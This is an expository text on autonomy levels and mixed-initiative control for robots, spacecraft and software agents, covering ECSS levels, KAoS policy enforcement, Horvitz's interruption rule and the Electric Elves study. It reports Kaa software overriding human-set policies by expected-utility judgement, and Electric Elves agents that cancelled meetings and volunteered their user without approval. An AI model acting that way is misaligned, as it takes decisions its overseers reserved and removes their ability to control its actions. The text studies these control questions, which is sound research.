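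ALFUS has reference levels from 0 to 10, but its table gives only five descriptions because levels 1 to 3 share one, as do 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. On the independence axis, a person working with a vehicle at levels 1 to 3 makes the decisions, sets waypoints and spends 66 to 95 per cent of the time interacting with it. At levels 4 to 6, the person approves decisions, sets tactical goals and interacts for 36 to 65 per cent of the time. At levels 7 to 9, the person sets strategic goals and interacts for 6 to 35 per cent of the time. Topics covered by the other two axes include teamwork, planning, risk and how quickly the surroundings change. Users define their own overall levels from the three ratings.

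The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) defined narrower levels of autonomy for uncrewed spacecraft in a standard on operability, or how well controllers can operate a spacecraft in flight. ECSS (2008) had three tables of levels, and the main one had four for carrying out a mission. At E1, ground controllers run the mission, and the spacecraft has a limited ability to keep itself safe. At E2, the spacecraft carries out a schedule that ground controllers have prepared. At E3, it adapts its operations to events on board, and at E4, it can replan the mission to meet goals. The other two tables dealt with storing data and recovering from faults.

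Unlike a single scale, the separate tables can show that a spacecraft follows a simple schedule but is very good at recovering from a failed component. ECSS (2025) has since replaced the 2008 edition.

Baker and Phillips propose six levels, modelled on those for cars and aircraft:

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What the ground does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enters a safe mode when something goes wrong | Analyses the situation and decides everything else |
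| 1 | Reports on its own condition and surroundings | Checks these reports and commands the spacecraft |
| 2 | Forecasts risks and plans responses | Evaluates the plans and starts any action |
| 3 | Responds to faults and risks by itself, and proposes mission plans | Approves mission plans |
| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports the results | Monitors the spacecraft regularly and helps plan missions |
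| 5 | Sets its own mission parameters and reports on request | Checks occasionally |

Messages between spacecraft and ground also change along this scale, from detailed commands and nearly raw data at the lower levels to messages about goals, and eventually strategy, at the higher levels.

Baker and Phillips intend their six levels for explaining spacecraft to lawmakers, officials and the public, perhaps in marketing material, and say the levels offer little help to anyone designing or building the software. They see autonomy as a continuous scale, despite dividing it into levels, and they deliberately leave out complexity. These limits are sensible, but leaving out complexity means that a satellite with one simple instrument could reach the same level as a probe that must find its way around an unfamiliar moon.

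### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades software agents by the user's role, from operator at level 1 through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at level 5. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user may be a person or another AI agent.

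They illustrate the levels with one agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same. A user asks it to help explain how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user plans the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports when asked. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the agent plans and does most of the work, consulting the user about what to explore. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but might have no way to take over directly.

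Feng and colleagues want developers to choose an agent's level of autonomy rather than raise it whenever the agent's capabilities improve. Their concept of autonomy is close to self-directedness alone. They use a separate term, agency, for the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. In Bradshaw and colleagues' framework, the lack of other tools would limit the agent's self-sufficiency, and therefore its autonomy.

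### One rover on three scales

A Mars rover might pick its own path but not its destination. Its controllers might plan for half an hour and then send it to a rock. The rover would drive for three hours, steering around boulders by itself, and report when it arrives.

On the ten-level scale, the choice of destination is at level 1 because people make it without the rover's help. The choice of path is at level 7 because the rover acts first and reports afterwards. The scale describes each choice well, but their average, level 4, describes neither. At that level, a computer suggests one option and leaves the decision to a person, which the rover never does. The average also leaves out the terrain and the length of the drive.

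ALFUS includes the terrain and the mission, but it is hard to apply. The mission probably belongs at levels 4 to 6, because one vehicle has a limited task and plans some of it on the way. The environment is harder to rate. The boulders don't move, which suggests a low level, but the risk is high because nobody can rescue a stuck rover.

The rover gets two conflicting ratings on the independence axis. Its controllers set waypoints, which puts it at levels 1 to 3. But they interact with it for half an hour in a session of three and a half hours, or about 14 per cent of the time, which puts it at levels 7 to 9. A single rating would hide the fact that people tell the rover exactly where to go and then leave it alone.

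The rover falls between levels 2 and 3 on Baker and Phillips's scale. It avoids boulders without asking for approval, and a spacecraft has that authority only at level 3. But a level 3 spacecraft also proposes mission plans, and people do that planning for this rover. Either level gives a rough idea of how the rover works with ground controllers, but the rating would be the same if the rover only had to drive over flat sand for ten minutes.

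A description using the five practical axes would be too long for a label, but an engineer could see from it which settings to change. The rover may take on single drives and choose its path, and it runs alone for three hours. Its controllers would still have to decide when it may refuse a command or call for help.

### Arguments for and against numbered levels

The problem with the rover's average is general. Miller and Parasuraman, as Goodrich and Schultz report, noted that such a scale may not suit a whole problem domain and is most useful when people apply it to each subtask. They suggested that a single level for a whole system is an average over its tasks.

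Kortenkamp and colleagues built software that set the level of autonomy for each action. In their simulated space station, an operator could choose a semi-autonomous mode in which the robot asked, before each basic action, whether the person or the robot should perform it. To load a light, for example, the person might pick it up by remote control and then let the robot put it in a pouch. Asking each time gives an accurate record of who did what, but the questions become a nuisance. The researchers concluded that operators also needed a way to hand over a group of actions at once.

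Johnson and colleagues argue that levels of autonomy are an incomplete basis for designing teams of people and machines, because a level describes how much the machine does alone but not how the people and the machine depend on each other. In the rover example, the level would not show that the controllers need pictures from the end of one drive to choose where the next should go.

The scales also have different top levels. At Sheridan's level 10, the computer ignores the person. A spacecraft at Baker and Phillips's highest level still answers requests for reports, which makes it more like Sheridan's level 8. Kortenkamp and colleagues put teamwork at the top, and so do Goodrich and Schultz, who think that working with people as a peer may be harder for a robot than full autonomy. Without the name of the scale, "level 4 autonomy" could mean a computer that only makes suggestions, a spacecraft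 that runs its own mission or an agent whose user approves its work.

People who buy and build spacecraft need shared terms. If an agency asks for "a highly autonomous satellite", two companies may offer very different machines at very different prices. If it asks for level E3, both know that the satellite must respond to events on board, and the agency can test whether it does. BSI's *Space engineering space segment operability*, on the British edition of the European standard, lists help with preparing proposals among the standard's uses. According to ECSS, making a spacecraft easier to operate can raise development costs but lowers the cost of operations and maintenance. A buyer who specifies a level can at least ask how much it would add to the first and save on the second.

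Levels are also useful for comparing systems, but only if the systems do similar work. Two satellites that photograph crops can reasonably share a scale, but a rover and a life-support system have too little in common. A higher level doesn't mean better software, since a spacecraft might have the authority to replan its whole mission and still do it badly. Baker and Phillips cite work by Hobbs and colleagues, who use separate readiness levels for the maturity of a technology.

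When levels are used in a specification, they should probably be applied to one function at a time, with the conditions written out. ECSS already expects each mission to select the applicable requirements and add its own. A contract could, for example, require automatic recovery from a failed sensor but leave orbit changes to ground controllers. The contract should also name the edition of the standard, because a draft revision that ECSS (2024) circulated had two tables of autonomy levels instead of three.

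Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" to tell other developers and agents how a given agent behaves. The certificate for an adjustable agent would need to give a range of levels, since a rover might choose its own path in the morning and follow its controllers' steering commands in the afternoon. It would also need to specify who may change the level within that range.

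## How mixed-initiative control differs from fixed-mode control

Mixed-initiative control leaves at least some decisions about who is in control, and when, until the work is under way. A rover that picks its own path in the morning and obeys steering commands in the afternoon may still be under fixed-mode control, if somebody planned the switch beforehand. The Progress docking was close to this, since controllers had decided before the approach where the cosmonaut would take over.

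### Allen's definition

The term "mixed-initiative" comes from research on conversation with computers. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) traces it to a 1970 paper by Jaime Carbonell about a teaching program that held a dialogue with its students. Either the program or the student could ask questions, whereas in an ordinary quiz program the program asks and the student answers.

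James Allen of the University of Rochester gave one of the best-known definitions of mixed initiative in his essay for the 1999 feature *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*. He called it "a flexible interaction strategy" in which each agent, human or computer, contributes what it does best. In the most general cases, he wrote, the agents negotiate their roles as they solve the problem instead of having them fixed in advance.

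Allen also recognised weaker forms. A program might volunteer urgent information, or interrupt to clear up a misunderstanding, without controlling the task itself. It might also lead subtasks that a designer has reserved for it. The parties negotiate who leads only in the strongest form.

A telephone menu lacks this flexibility. Ferguson and Allen (2007) define initiative as the ability to direct the group's behaviour, and they use the telephone menu as their example of a system that can hardly be working with its user. The caller contributes by pressing 3 for billing, but the menu's designer has already chosen every question and its order.

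Allen's definition is hard to apply because it depends on what each party does best. Guinn (1996) thought that initiative should always pass immediately to whoever can best handle the current task, and studied the idea in simulated dialogues between computer programs. Outside a simulation, somebody has to judge who that is, and a tired crew member or a robot with a dirty camera may misjudge their own fitness for the job. The definition also describes how the interaction should go, so read strictly, it would exclude a robot that took over a job and did it badly.

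### Three necessary conditions

Bradshaw and colleagues started from Allen's definition and asked what has to be true before initiative can be mixed at all. Their three conditions say nothing about who is best at what:

- The parties are engaged in a joint activity.
- Two or more of them could each achieve some aspect of some action.
- No set of policies already fixes who must do everything, and when.

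The overlap in the middle condition can be quite small, because an action has several aspects, such as noticing that it is due, starting it, carrying it out and checking the result. For example, the cabin robot cannot replace an air filter, but both it and a crew member can notice that one is clogged, so either could start the job.

The condition about policies rules out only policies that dictate everything the crew and robot do. For example, a crew could forbid the robot to touch the ventilation valve and require it to patrol every evening, but still leave open who photographs a panel.

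Adjusting an agent's autonomy can therefore create or remove opportunities for mixed initiative. When the crew first permits the robot to take inventories, their roles overlap because either can count the boxes. If the crew then requires the robot to count all of them at four o'clock every afternoon, the overlap remains, but they no longer have to settle who will count the boxes or when.

### Four vacuum cleaners

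Bradshaw and colleagues explain the difference using four vacuum cleaners: a manual one, a fully autonomous one, the original Roomba, and a hypothetical mixed-initiative model. The table below adds details to their example and applies the conditions to each machine.

| | Manual | Fully autonomous | Original Roomba | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to clean? | Person | Machine | Person | Either |
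| Who steers? | Person | Machine | Machine | Either |
| Who deals with a sock on the floor? | Person | Machine | Person | Either |
| Who empties the bin? | Person | Machine | Person | Person |
| Is it a joint activity? | No | No | Loosely | Yes |
| Could either party do some part? | No | No | Barely | Yes |
| Are any roles still open? | No | No | No | Yes |

The manual cleaner is a tool, and the fully autonomous one leaves its owner with nothing to do. Neither cooperates with its owner because, as David Woods remarked, "it's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all."

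The Roomba is a harder case. It is semi-autonomous, since it finds its own way around the floor after a person puts it down and switches it on. The machine and its owner depend on each other a little, so there is some joint activity. Their abilities also overlap slightly, because the owner could sweep the same floor with a broom. But the design settles who does what, and neither party can propose a different arrangement during the task. The Roomba therefore fails the third condition, even though its designers never wrote a policy.

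The mixed-initiative model might suggest cleaning before guests arrive, and its owner might ask it to wait. If it came across a sock, it could push the sock aside, ask for help or clean somewhere else first. The owner might clean the stairs and tell the machine to skip the landing. Emptying the bin is still the owner's job, but the machine still counts as mixed-initiative because the conditions do not require every role to be open to both.

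Later robot vacuums can follow a timetable and empty themselves into a dock. These features leave the owner less to do, so they move the machine towards full autonomy rather than mixed-initiative control.

### Joint activity and common ground

The idea of joint activity comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who studied conversation. Clark (2006), in *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, defines joint activities as those in which participants coordinate to reach what they take to be a common set of goals. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended his work to relay races, football coaching and driving in traffic. They replaced the common goal with two looser criteria, that the parties intend to work together and that their work is interdependent. Drivers on a motorway share hardly any goals beyond getting home safely, but they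 still have to coordinate.

Interdependence means that what each party does depends significantly on what the other does. If a crew member and a robot each count the boxes in a separate module and add up the totals at the end, they are working in parallel. Once the crew member starts moving boxes between the modules, each count depends on the other, and they have to coordinate to avoid counting some boxes twice.

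It is less clear what it would mean for a robot to intend to work with somebody. Klein and colleagues describe the commitment between people as a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to support coordination. The parties give up some short-term goals, acknowledge one another's signals, and give notice before they drop out. A designer can at least check whether a robot behaves this way. A robot that goes off to recharge in the middle of a repair without warning anyone has broken the compact, whatever it intended.

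Coordination also needs common ground, Clark's term for the information that people think they share ("Common ground," in *Using Language*, 1996). Klein and colleagues divide it into three parts. In a filter change on the station, the initial common ground is the procedure that the crew member and the robot both have before starting. The public events so far include the removal of the old filter, which both have on record halfway through. The current state of the activity includes the fan being off, which both can detect.

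Common ground goes out of date when someone leaves the room. In one case that Klein and colleagues describe, a senior anaesthetist left an operation to check on another patient. While he was away, the first patient's heart slowed, and the resident's treatment made it beat too fast. The senior doctor came back, looked at the monitors and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic" (too fast). The resident answered that this was better than "nice and bradycardic" (too slow). From this reply, the senior doctor could tell that the fast heart rate was the after-effect of a more dangerous problem, and the two could start looking for its cause.

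This is an example of repair, in which one party detects a gap in common ground and closes it. A few words were enough because the two had the same training and knew the case. A robot would have had to recognise from the remark what the doctor had missed, which is much harder than reporting a heart rate. Horvitz (2007), in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, treats mutual understanding of the joint activity as central to the problem. He says the parties have to converge on the goals, the setting, and what each will contribute and when.

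Conversation is an imperfect model for mixed-initiative interaction. Klein and colleagues warn that it leaves out planned teamwork that depends on precise timing, such as passing a baton. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work have also criticised Clark's theory. *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* argues that most of their criticisms concern the parts about spoken conversation, and it defends his broader account of joint action, which is the part that matters for a robot that rarely speaks.

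### Four ways to settle who does what

Clark identifies four coordination devices, which are things that people use to arrive at matching expectations about what happens next.

With *agreement*, the parties explicitly settle who will do what. For example, a crew member says she will count the lockers on the left, and the robot confirms that it will count those on the right. Agreement can cover a situation that nobody has met before, but it takes time and attention.

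A *convention* lets people and robots coordinate without discussing what to do each time. If robots on the station always give way to people at a hatch, a crew member can go through without checking what the robot is about to do. But crew members and visitors all have to know the convention.

*Precedent* comes from what the same parties did earlier. If the robot lit the panel yesterday while a crew member worked behind it, she may expect it to do so again today. A robot that ignores how earlier repairs were done will disappoint her, even if it follows all its instructions.

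*Salience* means that one choice stands out from the rest. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails and told them they would win only if an unseen partner gave the same answer. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. On the station, an open locker in a row of closed ones may be enough to show a person and a robot where to start, but only if it stands out to both. A robot that navigates by barcodes might not detect the open door.

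Fixed-mode control relies mainly on agreement and convention, both settled before the work starts. When roles are open, the parties rely much more on precedent and salience, which most machines handle worse than people do. Jiang and Arkin draw a related distinction between explicit coordination, which relies on messages such as a warning before taking over, and implicit coordination, in which teammates anticipate one another. Implicit coordination is quicker, but it works only when each party accurately understands what the others need and expect, so a robot that lacks this understanding should probably ask.

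### "Strong, silent" systems

Bradshaw and colleagues describe systems with only automatic and manual modes as "strong, silent", because they control much of the work but give people little information about what the automation is doing. These systems give the person either too little work or too much, with hardly anything in between. While all goes well, the person has almost nothing to do. When the automation fails, the person suddenly has to find out what happened, work out what to do and control everything by hand.

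A 1985 airliner accident shows how quickly this can happen. China Airlines Flight 006 was crossing the Pacific on autopilot when one of its four engines lost power. The crew concentrated on the engine while the aircraft slowed, and the autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust, which hid how bad the situation was. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the corrections stopped, and the aircraft rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control.

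Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers need to build in observability and directability from the start. Observability lets people see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next, and directability lets them redirect it smoothly when they see a reason to step in. An observable autopilot would have shown that it was nearing the limit of its ability to keep the wings level, and if it had also been directable, the captain could have taken over part of the flying without having to take over all of it at once.

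A machine could report everything and accept every correction while leaving all the initiative to its operator, so neither property is the same as mixed initiative. But open roles would be dangerous without these properties, since nobody can sensibly take over a job without knowing its state.

### A dispute over terms

Robin Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, distinguishes mixed initiative from adjustable autonomy. In her account, the agent in a mixed-initiative system decides how and when to interact with the person, whereas with adjustable autonomy someone outside the agent imposes that decision. She also holds that mixed-initiative systems generally consist of one user and one agent.

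Her distinction has some practical value because the two cases require different software. An agent that decides when to speak needs to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be and how useful the answer would be, while an agent under outside control needs rules and a way to enforce them.

Bradshaw and colleagues reply that one system can combine both approaches and, ideally, should. For example, the cabin robot might decide for itself whether a slightly odd air reading is worth reporting, under a crew rule that it may wake people only for an emergency. Cohen's distinction would separate the robot's judgement from the crew's rule, although whether the robot sounds an alarm at night depends on both. Bradshaw and colleagues also see no reason to restrict mixed initiative to pairs, and a station with several crew members, several robots and a ground team is a good example of a larger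 group that could use it.

The wider usage seems better here, partly because Dorais and colleagues had already allowed an autonomous system to adjust its own autonomy. Adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative remain distinct. A crew could change a robot's permissions every morning and then have it follow a strict timetable all day, which would be adjustable autonomy without mixed initiative. There could also be mixed initiative without adjustable autonomy if a person and a planning program passed a schedule back and forth all afternoon while the program's permissions stayed the same.

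For an initiative to count as mixed, Jiang and Arkin add the stricter requirement that each team member be allowed to take control of it from the others. They do not consider a system truly mixed-initiative if a person can take over from the robot but the robot can never take over from the person, as is the case in many systems that carry the label.

One classification divides a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and counts how many of these phases both the people and the robot may take over. If people set goals and make plans while the robot carries them out, the count is zero and the team is "disjoint". If both may take over all three, the count is three. The count treats all phases alike, although a robot that can override a crew's goals has far more serious power than one that can take over the steering.

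Their test would exclude a robot that may start an inventory when nobody else has but may never take one over from a crew member. Such a robot could still meet Bradshaw and colleagues' conditions. These looser conditions are probably more useful for a space station, because crews have good reasons to let a robot offer help long before they let it take charge.

In 2026, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib proposed a framework in which an agent's planning includes the conditions under which an operator steps in. They contrast this with separately designed autonomy modes and hard-coded constraints.

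### What open roles cost

The great advantage of a fixed division of work is that nobody has to discuss it. If a crew member has 40 lockers to check, at one minute each, a robot that takes half of them saves her 20 minutes. If the two settle every locker separately and each exchange takes 15 seconds, they use up 10 of those minutes. At 30 seconds an exchange, they use up all 20. Real exchanges may be quicker or slower, which is a matter for laboratory comparisons. Dividing the lockers once, at the start, takes almost no time, but it also returns the pair to nearly fixed roles.

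Distance makes negotiation far more expensive, so a Mars rover and its controllers on Earth can leave very little open during a drive.

An interruption delays a person for longer than it lasts, because they have to regain their train of thought afterwards. Jiang and Arkin warn that a badly timed intervention on a critical mission could be catastrophic. They distinguish robots that intervene as soon as a sensor triggers them from robots that first weigh the benefits and drawbacks. The first kind is suited to responding to a fire. The second kind might wait to ask a crew member about labels until she has finished working with a live electrical connector, but it needs a way to detect what she is doing.

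Saying nothing can also cause problems. If the robot and a crew member both notice a clogged filter and neither mentions it, both may start dealing with it, or each may leave it to the other. Duplicating the work wastes a few minutes, but if nobody does it, days can pass before anyone realizes the filter is still clogged.

Doubt about who has agreed to what can undo a simple plan. Klein and colleagues borrow an example from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in which Bob, who does not know the way home from a party, is to follow Alice's car. A third person arranges this, and Bob is not sure Alice has agreed. When she turns down a series of side streets, he decides she is lost and drives off. She then circles back to look for him. Both know how to drive, and either could have prevented the confusion by confirming the arrangement directly.

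Handovers carry a similar risk even between trained people. Jiang and Arkin cite a Florida man who had the wrong leg amputated after staff miscommunicated while handing over his care. A similar error could occur each time control passes between a crew member and a robot. When roles are left open, control passes more often and at moments nobody has rehearsed.

Klein and colleagues note that scattered groups, such as international peacekeeping missions, may struggle to maintain the commitment that coordination requires, and that some teams simplify their plans because they know they cannot manage complex interactions. A crew working with a new robot could similarly simplify its plans by fixing roles for anything urgent or dangerous and leaving them open for jobs like counting boxes, where a mistake only means counting again.

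## How software decides and enforces a change of autonomy

If a crew wants a robot to keep away from the ventilation valves but share the work of counting boxes, someone has to turn those wishes into rules the robot's software will follow. Programmers usually write such limits into the robot's code, where operators can't easily find them. In *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a typical result, in which an operator may be able to change a robot's speed limit but have no way to set a higher limit for emergencies.

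IHMC used KAoS, a set of software services that store rules outside the robot and check its actions against them. KAoS enforces the rules people choose, but someone still has to notice when a rule no longer suits the situation. IHMC tried to automate that judgement by adding a program called Kaa, which can override or change the rules. Researchers at the University of Southern California instead tried having each agent decide when to hand a decision to a person and when to take it back.

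### Four types of policy

A KAoS policy names an actor, an action and the circumstances in which the rule applies. Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, distinguish four types, shown here with examples for the cabin robot:

| Type | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A+ (positive authorization) | Permits an action | The robot may take inventories |
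| A− (negative authorization) | Forbids an action | The robot may not close ventilation valves |
| O+ (positive obligation) | Requires an action | The robot must report bad air to the crew |
| O− (negative obligation) | Waives a requirement | The robot need not patrol while the crew sleeps |

Under the waiver in the last row, the robot may still make a night patrol but doesn't have to. An obligation also needs a trigger, the event that makes it due, such as an air reading above a limit. Policies directly make two of the four adjustments, those to permissions and obligations. A person still has to fit a gripper or repair the network.

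KAoS interprets policies using an ontology, a formal vocabulary that records what kinds of actors and actions exist and how they relate. It might record that the cabin robot is a robot and that beeping is a way to give a warning. An operator can then write a single policy requiring all robots to warn people before they move. As Johnson and colleagues point out, the policy covers a new robot as soon as it joins the system, and each robot can give the warning in its own way, by beeping or flashing its lights.

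The ontology is written in OWL, a language designed for the web. Few operators would want to read OWL, so operators build policies from menus. After an operator picks an actor, the menus list only the actions that this kind of actor can perform. Once the operator picks an action, they list only the details that apply to it.

### Three policies for a spacecraft

The 2004 chapter by Bradshaw and colleagues illustrates policies with examples from the home. Similar policies for an uncrewed craft in orbit around the Moon might read:

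1. The craft may switch to a backup heater without asking (A+).
2. The craft may not change its orbit without a controller's approval (A−).
3. If the craft predicts a collision, it must ask a controller to approve a burn. If nobody answers within 30 minutes, it must make the smallest burn that avoids the collision (O+).

The first policy spares controllers a routine question. The second lets them decide on a maneuver that uses fuel and could bring the craft close to another operator's. The third includes a fallback so that the craft does not keep waiting until the debris arrives if a supervisor fails to answer, perhaps because the craft is behind the Moon or a ground antenna has failed.

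But the policies contradict each other. After 30 minutes of silence, the third requires a burn that the second forbids.

### Finding and resolving conflicts

The four types of policy form six pairs, three of which can conflict. One policy may permit an action that another forbids (A+ and A−), or require an action when another waives the requirement (O+ and O−). One policy may also require an action that another forbids (O+ and A−), as with the lunar craft. The other three pairs are compatible. For instance, a robot can be permitted to patrol without being required to.

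Even policies of opposing types conflict only if they cover some of the same actions. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues explain that the software sorts policies by precedence and compares each one with those below it, using a theorem prover to establish whether the actions overlap. This can reveal conflicts that a person might miss because the policies use different terms. For example, "No machine may enter the laboratory" conflicts with "the cabin robot may patrol every module" because the cabin robot is a machine and the laboratory is a module.

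KAoS can then harmonize the two policies by cutting back the one with lower precedence only as far as necessary. Suppose a policy permits four robots to enter any of five modules, which makes 20 combinations of robot and module. A policy with higher precedence forbids one of the robots, which has a leaking battery, from entering two of the modules. KAoS would replace the broad permission with two narrower ones. The first lets the other three robots enter all five modules (15 combinations), and the second lets the robot with the leaking battery enter the remaining three modules (3 combinations). Together they permit 18 combinations, all but the two that are forbidden. KAoS keeps a link to the original policy so that it can restore that policy if the prohibition is later removed.

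In 2004, precedence between conflicting KAoS policies depended only on their priority numbers and on which had been updated most recently. If precedence doesn't settle a conflict, KAoS refers it to an administrator, who can remove a policy, change its priority or have KAoS harmonize it. Jung and colleagues were also developing an option to split a policy into overlapping and non-overlapping parts.

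That makes automatic harmonization risky for the lunar craft. If the ban on unapproved burns had higher priority, KAoS could resolve the conflict by removing the fallback. The policies would then be consistent, but the craft would again wait as the debris approached. To prevent this, the person who writes the fallback has to give it priority over the ban or write the exception into the ban.

Policies that don't conflict can also cause problems together. In an example from Jung and colleagues, one policy bars members of a group from communicating with each other, and another bars them from communicating with anyone outside it. KAoS would find no conflict because both are prohibitions, but together they prevent the members from communicating with anyone. Jung and colleagues hoped that later versions of KAoS would flag such combinations and suggest ways to relax a policy when an actor has too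 many other duties to comply.

### Enforcement outside the agent's code

On a robot, KAoS enforces policies through a program called a Guard, which holds a local copy of them. A thin adapter translates between the robot's own commands and the terms in the ontology. When a person or the robot's planning software issues a command to move, the Guard checks it against the policies before the robot carries it out. Johnson and colleagues put the delay at around ten milliseconds, with no significant delay for commands that no policy covers. They exclude fast control loops, such as those for balancing, from these checks.

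According to Bradshaw and colleagues, KAoS enforces policies whether or not agents consent to them or even know about them, and wherever possible it blocks a forbidden action in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. This allows KAoS to govern very simple agents as well as faulty and malicious ones. Agents that can reason about policies can also check with KAoS whether an action is permitted, what duties it would trigger, or how to make it comply, for example, by removing a recipient from a message.

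Johnson and colleagues demonstrated the system with real robots in a NASA project on Mars exploration. An astronaut on a simulated excursion asked one of two nearby robots to take his picture. The robot was too far away, and a policy connected with an earlier task forbade it to move, so the request failed. The failure obliged the robot to notify the astronaut and, with his agreement, to try to pass the job to another robot. The second robot accepted, and another policy made it beep before it moved. The robots themselves only needed to be able to move, beep and take a picture, because all the teamwork came from policies that the operator had written.

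The demonstration shows that the mechanism works across several levels of detail, since the robot was forbidden only to move, not to take pictures. It does not show that astronauts would get more done with KAoS than with ordinary robots. Johnson and colleagues said their next step was to measure the benefits quantitatively.

They also cite an accident in which an uncrewed aircraft carried out a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots. Its operators knew the speed restrictions, but the aircraft had no information about them. Outside enforcement covers only the actions it can intercept and identify, so a policy could have blocked the command only if somebody had written one and the adapter passed taxi commands to the Guard.

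### Kaa: changing the rules automatically

A KAoS policy can include only the exceptions its author has foreseen. Kaa ("KAoS adjustable autonomy") is meant for situations in which following the existing policy would be a mistake. *Kaa* (2005) describes a working program that combines KAoS's ontologies with influence diagrams.

An influence diagram shows a decision, the uncertain facts that bear on it and the value of each possible result, with arrows showing what affects what. Software can use the diagram to calculate the expected utility of each option, which is the average value of its possible results weighted by their likelihood, and choose the option with the highest.

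Suppose a policy forbids the cabin robot to enter a laboratory where an experiment is running, and a smoke alarm goes off there. Using invented figures, say the alarm has a 70 per cent chance of being real. If the robot stays out, a real fire does 100 units of damage and a false alarm does none, so the expected damage is 70. If the robot goes in, it limits the damage from a real fire to 20 units, but if the alarm is false, it spoils the experiment, which counts as 30 units. The expected damage is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30, or 23, so Kaa should override the policy.

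With these values, the robot should go in whenever the chance of a real fire is above about 27 per cent. If the experiment were worth ten times as much, the robot should stay out even when the chance of a fire is 70 per cent. The calculation is easy, but someone has to supply numbers that will still be right in an emergency they have never seen.

Johnson and colleagues demonstrated a similar case in a project on security robots for transport. When Kaa detected a fire in an area that an operator had closed to robots, it made a one-time exception for robots that could help. They also had Kaa change what the robots could do as the US government's published threat level moved from green through yellow to red. This second use needs little more than a table of threat levels and permissions, so it is a weak test of whether Kaa can weigh utilities.

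In 2004, Jung and colleagues still hoped to complete a formal model of how such adjustments would work. The implementation followed in 2005, and Johnson and colleagues presented the demonstrations in 2006. The demonstrations used staged situations with an obvious right answer, so they do not show how often Kaa would make a good exception when the answer was less clear.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

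In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a rule for when an agent should interrupt a person with a question, which KAoS and a simple override leave mostly unspecified. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email for signs of a proposed meeting and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Acting is best when that probability is high, doing nothing is best when it is low, and asking is best in between. Asking is rarely the ideal outcome, because it interrupts the user whether or not they want help, but it never turns out very badly.

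The following values, again invented, show where the boundaries come from:

| | User wants help | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If the probability that the user wants help is *p*, the expected utility is *p* for acting, 0.7 + 0.1*p* for asking and 1 − 0.8*p* for doing nothing. Doing nothing and asking have equal expected utility when *p* is about 0.33, and asking and acting do when *p* is about 0.78. The program should therefore do nothing when *p* is below about 0.33, ask when it is between the two values, and act when it is above about 0.78.

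The range in which the program asks shrinks when the user is busy. If an interruption lowered both values for asking by another 0.2, the range would disappear, and the program should switch straight from doing nothing to acting at about 56 per cent. An agent that never asks may therefore be following a sensible rule with a high estimate of how much its questions annoy people.

The rule determines what the program should do at one moment, but not how long it should wait for an answer. That matters little for a calendar entry next week, but a great deal when other people are waiting.

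### The Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute discovered this in their own office. In their Electric Elves system, each member of the research group had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could move meetings, find a speaker for a research talk, order lunch and track its user's location. Its hardest regular task was deciding whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user usually knew the answer but might be away from a computer while colleagues waited in the meeting room.

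*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that the first version of Friday worked badly. Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and whether to do it without asking. When it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues wasted their time turning up to meetings. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself.

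This approach worked better, but the agents still made mistakes. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from a few examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after it ran out of time waiting for him. Another agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

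A five-minute limit treats every decision alike, although wrongly cancelling a meeting with the director is far worse than ordering the wrong sandwich. It also allows only two options for who decides, the person or the agent. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps that the agent follows until somebody makes the decision.

They write a strategy as a string of letters. H gives control to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the arrangements with the rest of the team to gain time, for example by postponing a meeting. H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and decides for itself if none comes. In HDA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides only if the extra time also runs out. Friday's first version always followed H in situations where it had learned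 to ask, and the second always followed H(5)A.

### When to stop waiting

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues use a model with four elements: the quality of each party's decision, the chance that a party has replied by a given time, the cost of keeping the team waiting, and the price and benefit of postponing. For the strategy of asking a person and taking over at time *T*, the expected utility is

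EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

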